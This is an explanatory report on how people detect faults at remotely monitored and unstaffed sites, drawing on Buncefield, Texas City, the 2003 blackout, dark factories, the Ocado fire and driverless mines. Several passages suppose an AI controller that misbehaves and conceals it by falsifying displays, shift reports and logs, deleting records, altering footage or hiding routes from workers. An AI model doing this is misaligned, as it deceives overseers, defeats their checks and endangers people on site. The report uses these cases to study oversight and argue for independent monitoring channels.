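# Human awareness and the detection of AI misbehavior at unstaffed automated sites

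## How people notice that an automated plant is going wrong

An unstaffed site is a factory, warehouse, mine, power station or other facility that normally runs with no people where the physical work happens. Its operators monitor it from a remote operations center, a control room away from the site, through telemetry (the measurements, alarms and images that equipment sends to the people or programs watching it). AI systems are taking over more control of these sites. Whether anyone would notice an AI system doing something unauthorized depends first on how people notice anything at a site remotely.

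Suppose a pump is filling a tank. The control room screen shows a normal level of 62 percent, but at the site the tank is full and liquid is running down its side.

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. A pipeline had been filling the tank, Tank 912, since the previous evening. At 03:05 the level on the control room display stopped rising, though the tank was still filling. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. The vapor cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people, according to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the account by Britain's safety and environmental regulators. Tanker drivers waiting to load and members of the public outside the depot were the ones who noticed the cloud. Counted from when the display froze, the time to detection (the interval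 between the start of a problem and the moment a person recognizes it) was nearly three hours. Staff were on duty throughout, but they were monitoring the tank on a screen.

### From the tank to the control room

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's handbook on industrial control systems, describes the usual arrangement. A sensor measures a physical property, here the height of the liquid, and sends the value to a controller at the site. The controller compares the value with a target and sends a command to the pump or a valve. This loop can run by itself, in cycles of milliseconds to minutes. A network then carries the values to a control center, where a server stores them, a screen displays them to a person, and software raises an alarm if one leaves its permitted range.

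Sensors can stick, as the gauge at Buncefield did, or their readings can keep changing but be wrong. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower. Its level transmitter covered a five-foot span near the bottom, and they filled the tower far above that span. The figures below are from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

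| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| Night shift stops filling | 99% (8.95 ft) | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 ft) | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 ft) | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 ft) | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 ft) | 158 ft |

Escaping vapor ignited sixteen minutes after the last of these readings. Somebody who watches a frozen reading long enough will at least find it odd, but a slow decline looks like a high level returning to normal.

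In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that automatic control "camouflages" a failure by compensating for it. If a tank springs a leak, a properly working controller runs the pump harder and holds the level at, say, 62 percent. That reading is accurate, but the downward trend that would have revealed the leak does not appear until the pump reaches its limit, and then the level drops fast.

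A network can delay values or block them altogether, which engineers call loss of view. Unless the software marks old values as old, a failed link looks the same as a steady process. Sometimes nobody has connected the data at all. Buncefield's supervisors controlled one of their three incoming pipelines and had no access to flow readings for the other two. They did not know that the flow in the line feeding Tank 912 had risen from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

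Someone still has to see the reading. Buncefield's single gauging screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and on the night of the accident Tank 912's window was at or near the back of a stack of windows. Staff relied on alarms instead, but the gauging system computed its three high-level alarms from the same frozen reading, so none of them could sound.

Alarm software can also fail silently. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost its alarms at 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the afternoon of the North American blackout. Its operators began to recognize their situation at about 15:42, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. Three major transmission lines failed in those 88 minutes, but the operators assumed nothing was wrong because they saw no alarms.

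At every one of these steps, someone with access can replace the true value with a false one. NIST's list of incidents a plant may face includes altered alarm thresholds and inaccurate information sent to operators to disguise unauthorized changes. Attackers sent operators such false information at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Altering only the display deceives the operator but leaves the controller and alarms using the true level, while altering the signal at the sensor corrupts all three. The access required may be ordinary. Every member of Buncefield's control room staff could change any setting in the gauging system, including alarm levels, though the Competent Authority found no sign that this played a part.

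### What a person on the site perceives

Someone standing beside a tank can notice a fault without instruments. They can hear the pump straining, smell petrol, see a puddle, and feel vibration through the floor or heat coming off a motor. They can also notice things that nobody installed a sensor to detect, such as a truck delivering a chemical the plant does not use or a robot arm moving during a scheduled stop. Much of the value of having a person on site comes from this, because instruments measure only the quantities their designers chose.

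People on the spot can also see whether a command had any effect. Twice in the month before the Texas City explosion, operators tried to move a pressure control valve from the control board, and colleagues outside saw that it stayed where it was. (They reported it. A supervisor later signed a form stating that all the control valves had been tested and worked.)

People near a plant can miss a problem or misreport it. Operators at Texas City were all around the tower, but they could not see the 158 feet of liquid inside because the walls were steel and the sight glass, a window fitted for the purpose, was dirty on the inside. The drivers at Buncefield noticed the petrol only once it had escaped. During the 2003 blackout, a tree-trimming crew saw a power line fault but named the wrong line when reporting it, which added to the confusion in the control room.

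Instruments are better than people at detecting slow drift, odorless gas, events too quick to see and anything inside a closed vessel. In 2003 equipment at an Ohio substation recorded a line disconnecting and reconnecting itself, which a passer-by would almost certainly have missed. Instruments also provide many more measurements. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* that operators in nuclear plants have to follow hundreds of interacting parameters. They could not get these by walking around the building. Still, a company that takes the last people off a site loses observers who were often late and imprecise but could notice things that nobody had specified in advance.

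### Situation awareness and supervisory control

Operators need more than readings to understand a plant. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley formally defined in 1995, according to IEEE's *Situational Awareness*. Endsley distinguished three levels. The first is perception, or registering the elements of the situation. For example, an operator sees that a tank's level display reads 62 percent and the pump is on. The second is comprehension, or understanding what those elements mean together. The operator realizes that the pump has been filling the tank for hours, so the level should have risen unless liquid is also leaving. The third is projection, or anticipating what comes next. The operator predicts that if no liquid is leaving, the tank will overflow before dawn.

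A false reading keeps operators from perceiving a plant's true state, but they can still catch the error through comprehension, by checking the reading against what else they know. At Buncefield, the display froze two and a half hours before the overflow. If the pipeline's whole flow went into Tank 912 at 550 cubic metres an hour, some 1,400 cubic metres arrived in that time, almost a quarter of the tank's capacity. Anyone who did that sum would have known that the display was wrong. But the supervisors didn't have the flow rate, and a flat level could be normal because tanks often supplied the tanker bays while they were filling. Later versions of the gauging software could compare the level with filling data and raise an alarm when they did not match. Operators at Texas City had a similar problem because their control board did not show the flows into and out of the tower in a way that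 made the imbalance clear.

Chen and colleagues built a statistical model from 212 event reports at Chinese nuclear plants, and their results suggest that training quality and stress are the main factors that degrade awareness in practice. That is plausible, but event reports are poor evidence about problems that everyone missed, because they exist only where somebody eventually noticed something.

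The human role at an automated plant is called supervisory control. A machine runs the loop of sensing and acting, while a person sets its goals, watches it, and intervenes or reprograms it when necessary. The engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues contrasted this with direct teleoperation, in which the person commands the machine's movements from a distance. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) draw on that work to distinguish two roles that are both called "human in the loop": being in an information loop, where a person learns what is happening, and being in a control loop, where a person can change it. They mainly criticize the phrase as applied to software that makes decisions in areas such as health care and finance, where they think the loop is a bad metaphor, but they accept that machine control involves a real loop.

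Even in machine control, people can have less control than they think. The screen at Buncefield showed a red emergency stop button for closing the tank valves, but the button had never worked, and several supervisors did not know that. To stop the pipeline filling Tank 912, they would have had to telephone another terminal or have someone press a call point on the neighboring site.

### Bainbridge's ironies

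Bainbridge started with designers, who see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. Automation has also removed the routine work that kept the operator able to do them.

Manual skill decays with disuse, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may make the process oscillate, and then cannot easily tell whether its odd behavior comes from the fault or from clumsy handling. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Deeper knowledge of how the plant responds comes from operating it. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of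 people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites vigilance studies from around 1950 to argue that people can watch a screen effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore have to rely on alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

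The hardest problem Bainbridge raises arises when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do. The operator cannot check those decisions in real time, since the computer works faster and weighs more factors, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough to do the job, it is unclear how far it can be trusted to judge the results. She called the operator's role "an impossible task", and she was writing about computers that followed fully specified rules.

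The argument fits the Texas City accident closely. Starting up a unit is an infrequent, dangerous job, and the operators had no simulator on which to practise it. Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had found that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal running. The argument fits Buncefield less well, because the supervisors there were far from underemployed. They worked twelve-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week, managing tanks and pipelines with too little information, and they relied on the alarms because they were busy. A quiet, reliable unstaffed site could leave operators out of practice, as at Texas City, while a remote center where a few people cover many sites could overload them, as at Buncefield. Experiments have since measured how much worse people handle failures when they are "out of the loop", or no longer taking part in control.

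Bainbridge recommended giving operators a period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical, and designing automation to fail obviously instead of degrading gracefully. Where a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient. With AI, the loss of efficiency could be large, because people often use AI for speed and complexity beyond human ability.

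### Malfunction, misbehavior and concealment

The instrument failures at Buncefield and Texas City and the alarm failures in Ohio were all malfunctions, meaning departures from intended operation that no person or system is pursuing or hiding. AI misbehavior is conduct by an AI system that its operators did not authorize and would stop if they understood it. It can be open or hidden, and it need not be malicious.

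If the level gauge on a tank filled by a pump sticks and the tank overflows, that is a malfunction. If an AI controller overfills the tank on purpose, for example because its instructions reward throughput, and the display shows 104 percent, that is misbehavior that anyone who looks will see, and the alarm will probably sound. If the AI overfills the tank and sends 62 percent to the display, the misbehavior is hidden.

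Malfunctions leave clues. The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, and a decent fault log would have exposed the pattern. A stuck gauge also doesn't affect the flow meter next to it, so the two readings soon disagree, and a person or a program can catch the disagreement. An AI that conceals a problem can remove these clues. If the same AI runs the pump, relays the readings and writes the shift report, it can reduce the reported inflow to match the reported level, so that no reported value crosses an alarm threshold. The maintenance log, the shift report and the screen then all agree. An operator who does everything right, including the arithmetic that would have prevented the Buncefield explosion, finds nothing wrong.

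The accidents therefore probably understate the difficulty. If a stuck gauge could mislead a staffed control room for three hours, a system that adjusts its reports to match whatever the staff check could presumably mislead them for longer, given the same instruments. But an AI that reports honestly could spot a sticking gauge far sooner than a tired supervisor, and a dishonest one may make mistakes in its fabrications. A spill also leaves evidence in a supplier's invoice, in a drain, or as a smell that neighbors notice, and the AI may control none of these.

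Each of those is an independent channel, a source of information about the site that the monitored system cannot alter. Duplicate sensors do not qualify if their readings all pass through the same software. NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a deliberate attack, and that combining safety and control systems can give an intruder access to both. It recommends considering analog gauges and alarms, which can show the true state of the equipment when digital readings are corrupted. But someone has to travel to an unstaffed site to read its gauges.

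Independent safeguards can also be installed and still not work. Tank 912 had a separate high-level switch, designed to close the pipeline valves automatically. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the installers left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was an anti-tampering device. The tower at Texas City had a separate hardwired alarm, which did not sound. The day before the explosion, a supervisor had told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was no time.

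People also have to believe the reports they receive through an independent channel. At 14:32 on the day of the 2003 blackout, a neighboring utility called FirstEnergy to say that a shared line had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's staff had seen nothing at their end. They discussed the report with concern but didn't pursue it because they had no evidence of it in their own control room. When the neighbor called again at 15:19, the operator said there was no problem because there had been no alarms. Power plant operators, including one at a nuclear station, also called to report voltage spikes. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, one FirstEnergy operator concluded that it must be "somebody else's problem". The first correct report from outside came seventy minutes before anyone in the control room recognized that their own system was failing.

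## Lights-out factories and automated warehouses

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, can produce for some time without workers on the floor. It is called that because robots do not need lighting. The term covers sites as different as a plastics shop that runs unattended overnight and an ore-processing plant that people direct from a building 2 km away. People still enter nearly all of these sites to load materials, clean, repair or inspect.

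### FANUC's factories near Mount Fuji

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controls, uses robots to build robots in a factory complex at the foot of Mount Fuji. By 2003 the site could run unsupervised for up to a month, according to a CNN Money report repeated in VnExpress's *No lights, no workers*. That matches the "720 h unattended continuous manufacturing system" described by Kusuda (2008) in *Direct input and output system*, since 720 hours is 30 days. Kusuda gave much of the credit to the material-handling equipment, which keeps the robots supplied with metal and which earlier reports had neglected in favor of the robots.

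FANUC describes its own factories as only partly automated. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* reports that the machining cells can run unmanned "for long hours, including nights and weekends", and that robots do the casting, the painting and all the assembly of some electronic components. Workers still assemble spindles and the heavy parts of molding machines, with help from collaborative robots. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* reports that 13 groups of robot cells run unattended for long periods at a newer machining plant in Tsukuba, but that the company is still struggling to automate visual inspection and the inspection of screws.

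These are a vendor's descriptions of its own showcase, but a visitor's account is consistent with them. In *More Robots = More Jobs*, Anderson (2014) describes touring one of the Mount Fuji factories with a busload of customers. They saw rows of untended machines, and the whole group turned to stare at the only worker in sight, who was carrying what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment.

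### Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing's Changping district in February 2024. Its chief executive, Lei Jun, announced that "100% of the key processes are automated", New Atlas reported. At first, the company often called the plant a dark factory, according to All About Industries. Xiaomi advertised a rate of one phone per second, but SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* corrects this to one every 3.15 seconds, or ten million a year.

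Reporters who have since visited found many people working there. Zhakiyanova (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory*, described bright, white halls where about 220 workers oversee a 310-metre line, inspect products and step in when something goes wrong. Schmidt, in *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, saw a production stage where people clean camera lenses under a microscope. Workers also load components into the circuit-board machines and move finished phones to the packaging equipment, according to Huy Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*. Xiaomi puts the plant's overall automation at 81 percent, but none of these reporters explains what that percentage measures.

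Schmidt compares Xiaomi's line with a conventional one, which needed about 450 employees and 600 metres to make 300 phones an hour. Xiaomi's makes 600 an hour with about a quarter of the labor per phone. If both figures count staff the same way, Xiaomi's line is much shorter but almost as densely staffed, with one employee for every 1.4 metres compared with one for every 1.3 metres on the conventional line.

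Xiaomi does have unlit workshops elsewhere, the injection molding and sheet metal shops at its appliance factory in Wuhan, where 161 mobile robots carry parts between stations. These details come from Gizmochina's *Xiaomi unveils fully automated smart home appliance factory in Wuhan* (2025), which relies on the company's claims.

### Guanbaoshan and Shenyang

Guanbaoshan, an ore-processing plant belonging to the Chinese steelmaker Ansteel, comes much closer to being truly unstaffed. In *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a September report for the state news agency Xinhua, 武 and 洪 (2026) described two large ball mills (rotating drums that grind ore) running while inspection and cleaning robots worked around them. Staff control the whole process from an operations center 2 km away. China Daily's *Ansteel embraces intelligent manufacturing* had called the plant "almost unmanned" two years earlier. Both outlets are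 state media and were promoting a national policy. 武 and 洪 do not mention who repairs the mills, which wear out as they grind ore, or how often anyone goes in.

They also visited Shenyang Machine Tool at ten at night and found almost nobody there. Carts delivered workpieces to more than ten large machining centers, and robot arms clamped them in place. A manager said that one worker used to tend one or two machines and load them by hand, and that efficiency had since risen 50 percent. Three of the company's workshops now run this way. AI software there raises an alarm when it detects open flames or someone smoking, so people evidently still come in.

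武 and 洪 report that China has more than 56,000 basic-level "smart factories", 9,000 advanced ones, 500 at the level above that and 15 at the top. These figures do not show how common full lights-out operation is. The official criteria, *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件*, require a basic-level smart factory to collect its core data in real time and automate its key production steps, but it can still have a full workforce.

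Fully dark factories seem to be rare. Even Siemens, which sells software for them, describes dark cells (small groups of machines) as more common in its *Lights-out factory*. Seisanzai Japan (2019) reported on a Japanese machine-tool plant that could run unmanned for up to 72 hours, with operators making small batches by day and robots making larger ones at night. Cost is a major reason. In The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002), an IBM manager recalled planning for printer factories with no people, until the company realized that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money". *Lights-Out Factory* (Subramonian, Kadirgama and colleagues, 2026) still lists cost as an obstacle, along with malfunctions and poor adaptability to disruption.

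### How anyone notices a fault

The crudest way to detect an overnight fault is to come in the next morning and look. Mitsubishi Electric's *Running laser-processing machines in continuous automatic operation* describes the typical case, in which a defect occurs during the night and staff arrive to find the machine stopped and the work unfinished. That is annoying but harmless. It is worse if the machine keeps running. A professor told The Wall Street Journal about a small machine shop where a die broke one night during production of parts from a costly alloy. The machine could not report the break, and staff found "things all over the floor in the morning". The loss wiped out the quarter's profit.

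Condition monitoring is meant to prevent this. A worn bearing makes a machine vibrate differently, and a motor driving a jammed conveyor draws more current. Sensors record these changes continuously, and software raises an alert when a reading drifts outside its usual range. Huy Duc reports that Xiaomi's plant has tens of thousands of sensors, which measure things like soldering temperature, the pressure on robot arms and conveyor vibration. FANUC (2025) sells a system that gathers data from a factory's robots and predicts which will fail. Customers can keep the data on a server inside the factory or send it to the cloud, but FANUC's service engineers analyze it only for those who choose the cloud.

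Machine vision does the same for products. TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots to be deployed across its factories* (2025) reports Lei's claim that an X-ray machine and an AI model check a large car casting in two seconds, ten times faster than people and more than five times as precisely.

Inspection robots replace workers' rounds of the plant. China Daily reports that robots at the Tashan coal mine patrol the tunnels and scan for faults with thermal cameras. *井下中央泵房智能无人值守设计及应用* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of an underground pump house that staff start with one click from the surface, while robots inspect its substation. 郭, 张 and colleagues (2022) found in *基于机器人巡检的矿冶领域四足机器人开发研究* that inspection robots had succeeded only in certain typical mining and smelting settings, because the sites are complicated and the equipment varied. Engineers built a digital twin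 of the Guanbaoshan grinding workshop (a computer model kept up to date with sensor data) so that inspection could run without people. Their paper, *基于数字孪生的关宝山选厂磨磁车间信息物理系统建立实践*, describes condition monitoring of this kind of equipment in China as still rudimentary.

An unstaffed site needs a way to alert someone when something goes wrong. Air Products, an industrial-gas company, already had one in 2002, according to The Wall Street Journal. When a motor overheated or a valve stuck at one of its small plants, the machines sent a signal to an operator at home, who was responsible for several plants across a region. The operator tried to restart the process by computer and drove to the site if that failed. If there was imminent danger, safety systems shut the plant down without waiting for the operator.

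All of this works only as well as the software behind it, which is often the same software that runs production. According to SlashGear, Xiaomi's platform handles scheduling, machine vision, defect detection, logistics and maintenance alerts. It also adjusts the process, for example by recalculating the pump pressure when the weather changes the thickness of the glue.

| What detects the fault | Example | Relation to the software that runs production |
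|---|---|---|
| Sensors, machine vision, maintenance alerts | Xiaomi, Changping | Same platform |
| Alerts to remote staff | Siemens' software | Same software |
| Prediction of robot failures | FANUC's monitoring system | Separate server, but the robots supply the data |
| Inspection robots | Guanbaoshan | Probably connected: 武 and 洪 report that robots there follow the system's instructions |
| Staff arriving in the morning | Mitsubishi Electric's case | Independent |

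Having the same software control and inspect production mostly helps with ordinary malfunctions, because the software can check the glue's thickness against the pump's pressure. It is a serious weakness if the software is at fault. If Xiaomi's platform set the pump pressure too low to save glue and passed the weak joints as sound, the company's yield, which a marketing director put at 99 percent in *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (Chiang, 2025), would not fall. Nothing suggests that the platform does this. If it did, the workers who inspect phones might catch it, but a plant with no inspectors would have to wait until customers returned phones that came apart.

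Even without misbehaving, automation can hide faults by compensating for them, as Bainbridge warned. When a vision sensor at FANUC's Tsukuba plant fails to detect a part, the cell repeats the step without stopping. This keeps production going overnight, but it also makes a failing sensor look like a slightly slow cell unless somebody checks how often the cell retries.

### When robots do the maintenance

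Machines are also taking over some of the upkeep. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes devices that clean the dies in the company's sheet metal factory. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* explains that automated equipment in its new motor-parts plant swaps the jaws that grip the metal and tops up the cutting fluid. A Tsinghua University group (2025) that toured Changping reported that "automated maintenance" reduces manual oversight there. These are routine chores, and people still do the repairs. But Lei expects large numbers of humanoid robots in Xiaomi's factories within five years, and they could take on more of the upkeep.

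A technician who opens a machine to grease it may also happen to notice a cracked hose, metal flakes in the oil, or the smell of burnt insulation. Staff may come across signs of AI misbehavior in the same way. If an AI system ran an unauthorized job overnight and deleted the record, the person who emptied the waste bin in the morning might find shavings of a metal that the plant had no order for. A robot would just empty the bin, unless someone had thought to have it check the contents. It is hard to tell how many such discoveries plants miss when they operate without staff, because technicians' chance observations are probably seldom recorded.

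But people also cover up faults, usually with good intentions. Samuel Pierson, who ran a plastics company in Connecticut, built a separate lights-out factory because he did not want workers fiddling with the machines. He told The Wall Street Journal that workers found ways to keep a faulty process going, and that he would rather come in to a broken machine and work out the root cause.

Automation often removes unpleasant or dangerous work. FANUC admits that its old machining plants were "harsh", with cutting-fluid mist in the air. China Daily reports that robots at a steel plant in Inner Mongolia separate slag from molten steel. The robots at Tashan enter coal tunnels in place of inspectors. Sensors measure continuously, whereas a technician on rounds sees each machine for a few minutes. A well-instrumented dark factory probably detects more of the gradual wear that condition monitoring is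 designed to catch than a staffed factory with few instruments.

### The fire at Ocado's Andover warehouse

Ocado, a British online grocer, opened a highly automated warehouse in Andover, Hampshire, in 2015. Robots drove across the top of two storage grids and picked groceries from below. Each grid was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Engineers worked in the building, but the grids were not designed for human access.

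At 01:41 on 5 February 2019, a charging robot caught fire at Ocado's warehouse in Andover. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) attributes the ignition to arcing, a spark jumping across an electrical gap. The BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reports that the fault set fire to the robot's plastic lid. The warehouse's air-sampling detection system was meant to give early warning, but it did not detect the fire as designed. The authority does not explain why, a question that the fire-safety trade publication IFSEC Global also raised.

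An engineer at Ocado's Andover warehouse saw the fire at 02:15, 34 minutes after it started. Staff tried to put it out themselves instead of calling the fire service, and at 02:26 the sprinklers came on. Staff then turned the sprinklers off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. They turned them back on once they realized it was still burning, and only then called for help, about an hour after ignition. The fire lasted four days and destroyed the building. Ocado put the cost at £100 million, according to BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*.

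A person noticed the fire that the detection system had missed, but people then made it worse by calling the fire service late and switching off the sprinklers. An empty building would have had nobody to see the flames at 02:15 or to switch off the sprinklers. If the sprinklers had automatically alerted the fire service when they activated at 02:26, the call would have gone out about 15 minutes earlier than it did. It is uncertain whether that would have saved the warehouse. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019) names the late call and the sprinkler shutdown as contributory factors, and concludes that, given those factors, firefighters could not have prevented a total loss.

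Better instruments would probably have helped more than another person watching. Ocado's cameras recorded the fire starting and spreading, but no system used the footage to raise an alarm. Flame-detection software like that at Shenyang Machine Tool is designed to do this, if it works as Xinhua reports. The chilled grid already had heat sensors, and after the fire Ocado decided to add them to the ambient grid, where the fire had started, according to Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault*. Ocado has since rebuilt the warehouse, again with hundreds of robots.

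The Times reported in *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse ‘hampered’ firefighters* that, according to some firefighters, robots kept moving around the grid while crews fought the fire. If so, a remote supervisor who checked only whether the robots were running could have thought the warehouse was fine.

The fire burned for half an hour before anyone noticed, even though it gave off smoke, heat and light. A fleet of robots sending the wrong goods to the wrong place would give off none of these, so it might go unnoticed for longer. Investigators could date the ignition to the minute because the camera footage was accurate. If the software directing the robots had also managed the footage and altered it, investigators would have had only the engineer's account and whatever remained of the charger.

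## Driverless mines and ore trains in Western Australia

Rio Tinto's staff direct its iron ore mines in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, from an operations center near Perth Airport, about 1,500 km to the south. Ocado's engineers, by contrast, were in the building when their warehouse caught fire. Rio Tinto began introducing driverless equipment in the late 2000s, and its mines are now the longest-running large example of remotely directed heavy industry.

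A reporter for the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* visited Rio Tinto's controllers in 2024. They sat at monitors grouped by mine and directed 17 mines with more than 360 self-driving trucks, nearly 40 self-driving drills and most of a railway. Other staff ran processing plants and port equipment. Rio Tinto's competitors use the same technology. At the Roy Hill mine, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes without drivers, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

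Many people still work at the mines. Greater Nammuldi has more than 50 driverless trucks and about 400 workers on site at any one time. Many jobs still need a person because manufacturers are still developing excavators, loaders and bulldozers that can work without an operator. Most of the accidents below therefore involve a driverless machine and a person near it.

### What the machines decide

A haul truck follows courses that people have laid out in the control system. A controller tells it where to go, and its computers drive it there. Lasers and radars at the front and rear detect obstacles, such as a rock that has fallen off the truck ahead.

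Crewed vehicles can share the roads with the driverless trucks only if they carry high-accuracy GPS. The system draws a virtual bubble around each crewed vehicle, and the trucks slow down or stop to stay clear of it. Before a vehicle enters the zone, a controller confirms over the radio that it is visible in the system. A touch screen in the cab shows the driver every vehicle nearby, along with "permission lines", which mark the routes the driverless trucks are about to take. Each vehicle also has a red emergency button that can stop the system.

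The ore trains, which are 2.4 km long and carry around 28,000 tonnes, work in a similar way. Rio Tinto calls the system AutoHaul. Rio Tinto's *How did one of the world's largest robots end up here?* (2019) explains that a controller in Perth sets the route, and computers on the train and at the center do the rest. They hold the train to the speed limit, keep it away from other trains, check that level crossings are clear, and stop it if a wheel develops a fault or a coupling breaks. Cameras on the locomotives stream live video to Perth, according to the Government of Western Australia's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul*. AutoHaul made its first delivery in July 2018. A year later, Jackson reported, 90 percent of the company's heavy-haul trains were running unattended. The state's environmental regulator, DWER (2026), puts the network at about 1,980 km of track. Rio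 Tinto's principal engineer said in National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* that the company kept enough drivers for shunting and for recovering broken-down trains.

### The safety record

Driverless trucks seem to have made these mines much safer. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of haul truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine, where the incident rate fell by more than 90 percent over the four years spanning the arrival of driverless trucks. Rio Tinto has reported about a tenfold difference in near-collisions between its driverless and crewed sites. Both figures come from the companies' own records, and a before-and-after comparison at one mine cannot rule out other causes. But the effect is large, and part of the explanation is that nobody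 is in the cab. A driver could have been killed when lightning struck a driverless truck on a ramp and a tyre exploded, damaging the cab, or when another truck slid on a wet ramp and rolled onto its cab side.

Automating the trains also reduced the danger from road travel. Rio Tinto used to transport train drivers 1.5 million km a year by road to and from shift changes, and AutoHaul makes most of those trips unnecessary.

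Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also reviewed 53 incidents involving driverless trucks that Western Australia's mine safety regulator summarized between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a crewed vehicle strayed into a driverless truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. In ten, a truck lost traction on a wet road. In another incident, a truck reversed into a parked truck after a wi-fi dropout. Another truck had stopped on a ramp, and a worker got in to drive it away manually. The stopped truck had not yet begun broadcasting its position, so a passing driverless truck hit it, even though every component had worked as designed.

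These summaries cannot be used to calculate an incident rate because they do not show how far the trucks drove, and they include only incidents that somebody noticed. One driver passed less than 10 metres in front of a turning truck, carried on and told nobody. Replays of the system's data later revealed the near miss. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver over-trusted the truck to stop and so saw no need to give way. The replays exposed what a person had failed to report, and they were useful because the truck's software had no reason to hide the near miss. An AI that conceals its conduct presents the reverse problem, since its own records may not reveal what it did.

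### The water cart at Jimblebar

In August 2014, a driverless truck hauling waste rock on the night shift collided with a crewed water cart, which sprays the roads to keep dust down. The official account, WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, does not name the mine, which was reportedly Jimblebar.

A control room operator had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and drive around a loop, so that it would end up under an excavator's bucket. The truck's software had the loop on its map, but the driver of the water cart coming the other way did not know about the turn. Although the intersection existed in the control system, nobody had put up signs, marked it on the ground, or told drivers what it was for.

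The driver had a screen for monitoring the truck's path. WorkSafe Western Australia found only that the driver was "not fully aware" of its intended route. The truck detected the cart once it was in the way, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The driver recognized the danger at about the same moment, tried to steer clear, and escaped with minor injuries.

Before the truck began to turn, the control system already had the one fact that would have prevented the crash. No sensor had failed, and nothing had been hidden. The person on the spot at Jimblebar had worse information than the control system because the mine's real road layout was now in software. The reverse was true at Buncefield, where the control room had a false picture while people outside could see the petrol. An AI that planned the mine's roads could deliberately mislead people in the pit by leaving a route off their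 screens, and they would have only the truck's lights and movements to go by.

### The train collision of May 2024

Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, a loaded AutoHaul train ran into the back of a broken-down one about 80 km from Karratha. The fullest account is the Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024). The union represents the rail crews, so it is a good source for what they experienced, but its explanation of what happened in the control room is partly inferred.

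At 8:05 the previous evening, a driverless train with 240 loaded wagons had snapped in two while crossing a crest. Rio Tinto knew and sent crews, who took away the front part. Six workers then waited at the northern end of the remaining 222 wagons to couple them to a relief locomotive. Controllers let a relief locomotive approach a disabled train by sending it an "on-site" override, which relies on a driver aboard to stop short. The union believes a controller instead sent the override to a loaded AutoHaul train coming from the south, with nobody aboard to notice the mistake. A supervisor was supposed to check and approve the command first.

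At around 12:10 a.m., someone the union does not identify made a mayday call over the radio, warning of a potential collision. The crew thought the warning might be about the relief locomotive. Two of them were aboard the disabled train and got off. At about 12:23, the second train hit the far end, derailing its three locomotives and some wagons. The union's account does not explain why the second train could not be stopped in the roughly 13 minutes after the call.

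According to *Fully loaded Rio Tinto's autonomous train crashes in Australia*, Rio Tinto said that there had been no people in the vicinity. The company could defend that phrase because the crew were probably about 2 km from the point of impact, given the length of the train, but they were still working on the train that was hit. In its first statement, quoted in Mining Magazine's *Autonomous train derailment under investigation* (2024), the rail regulator said that a recovery train had hit the train it was sent to recover. That conflicts with the union's version, in which the relief locomotive was not involved in the crash.

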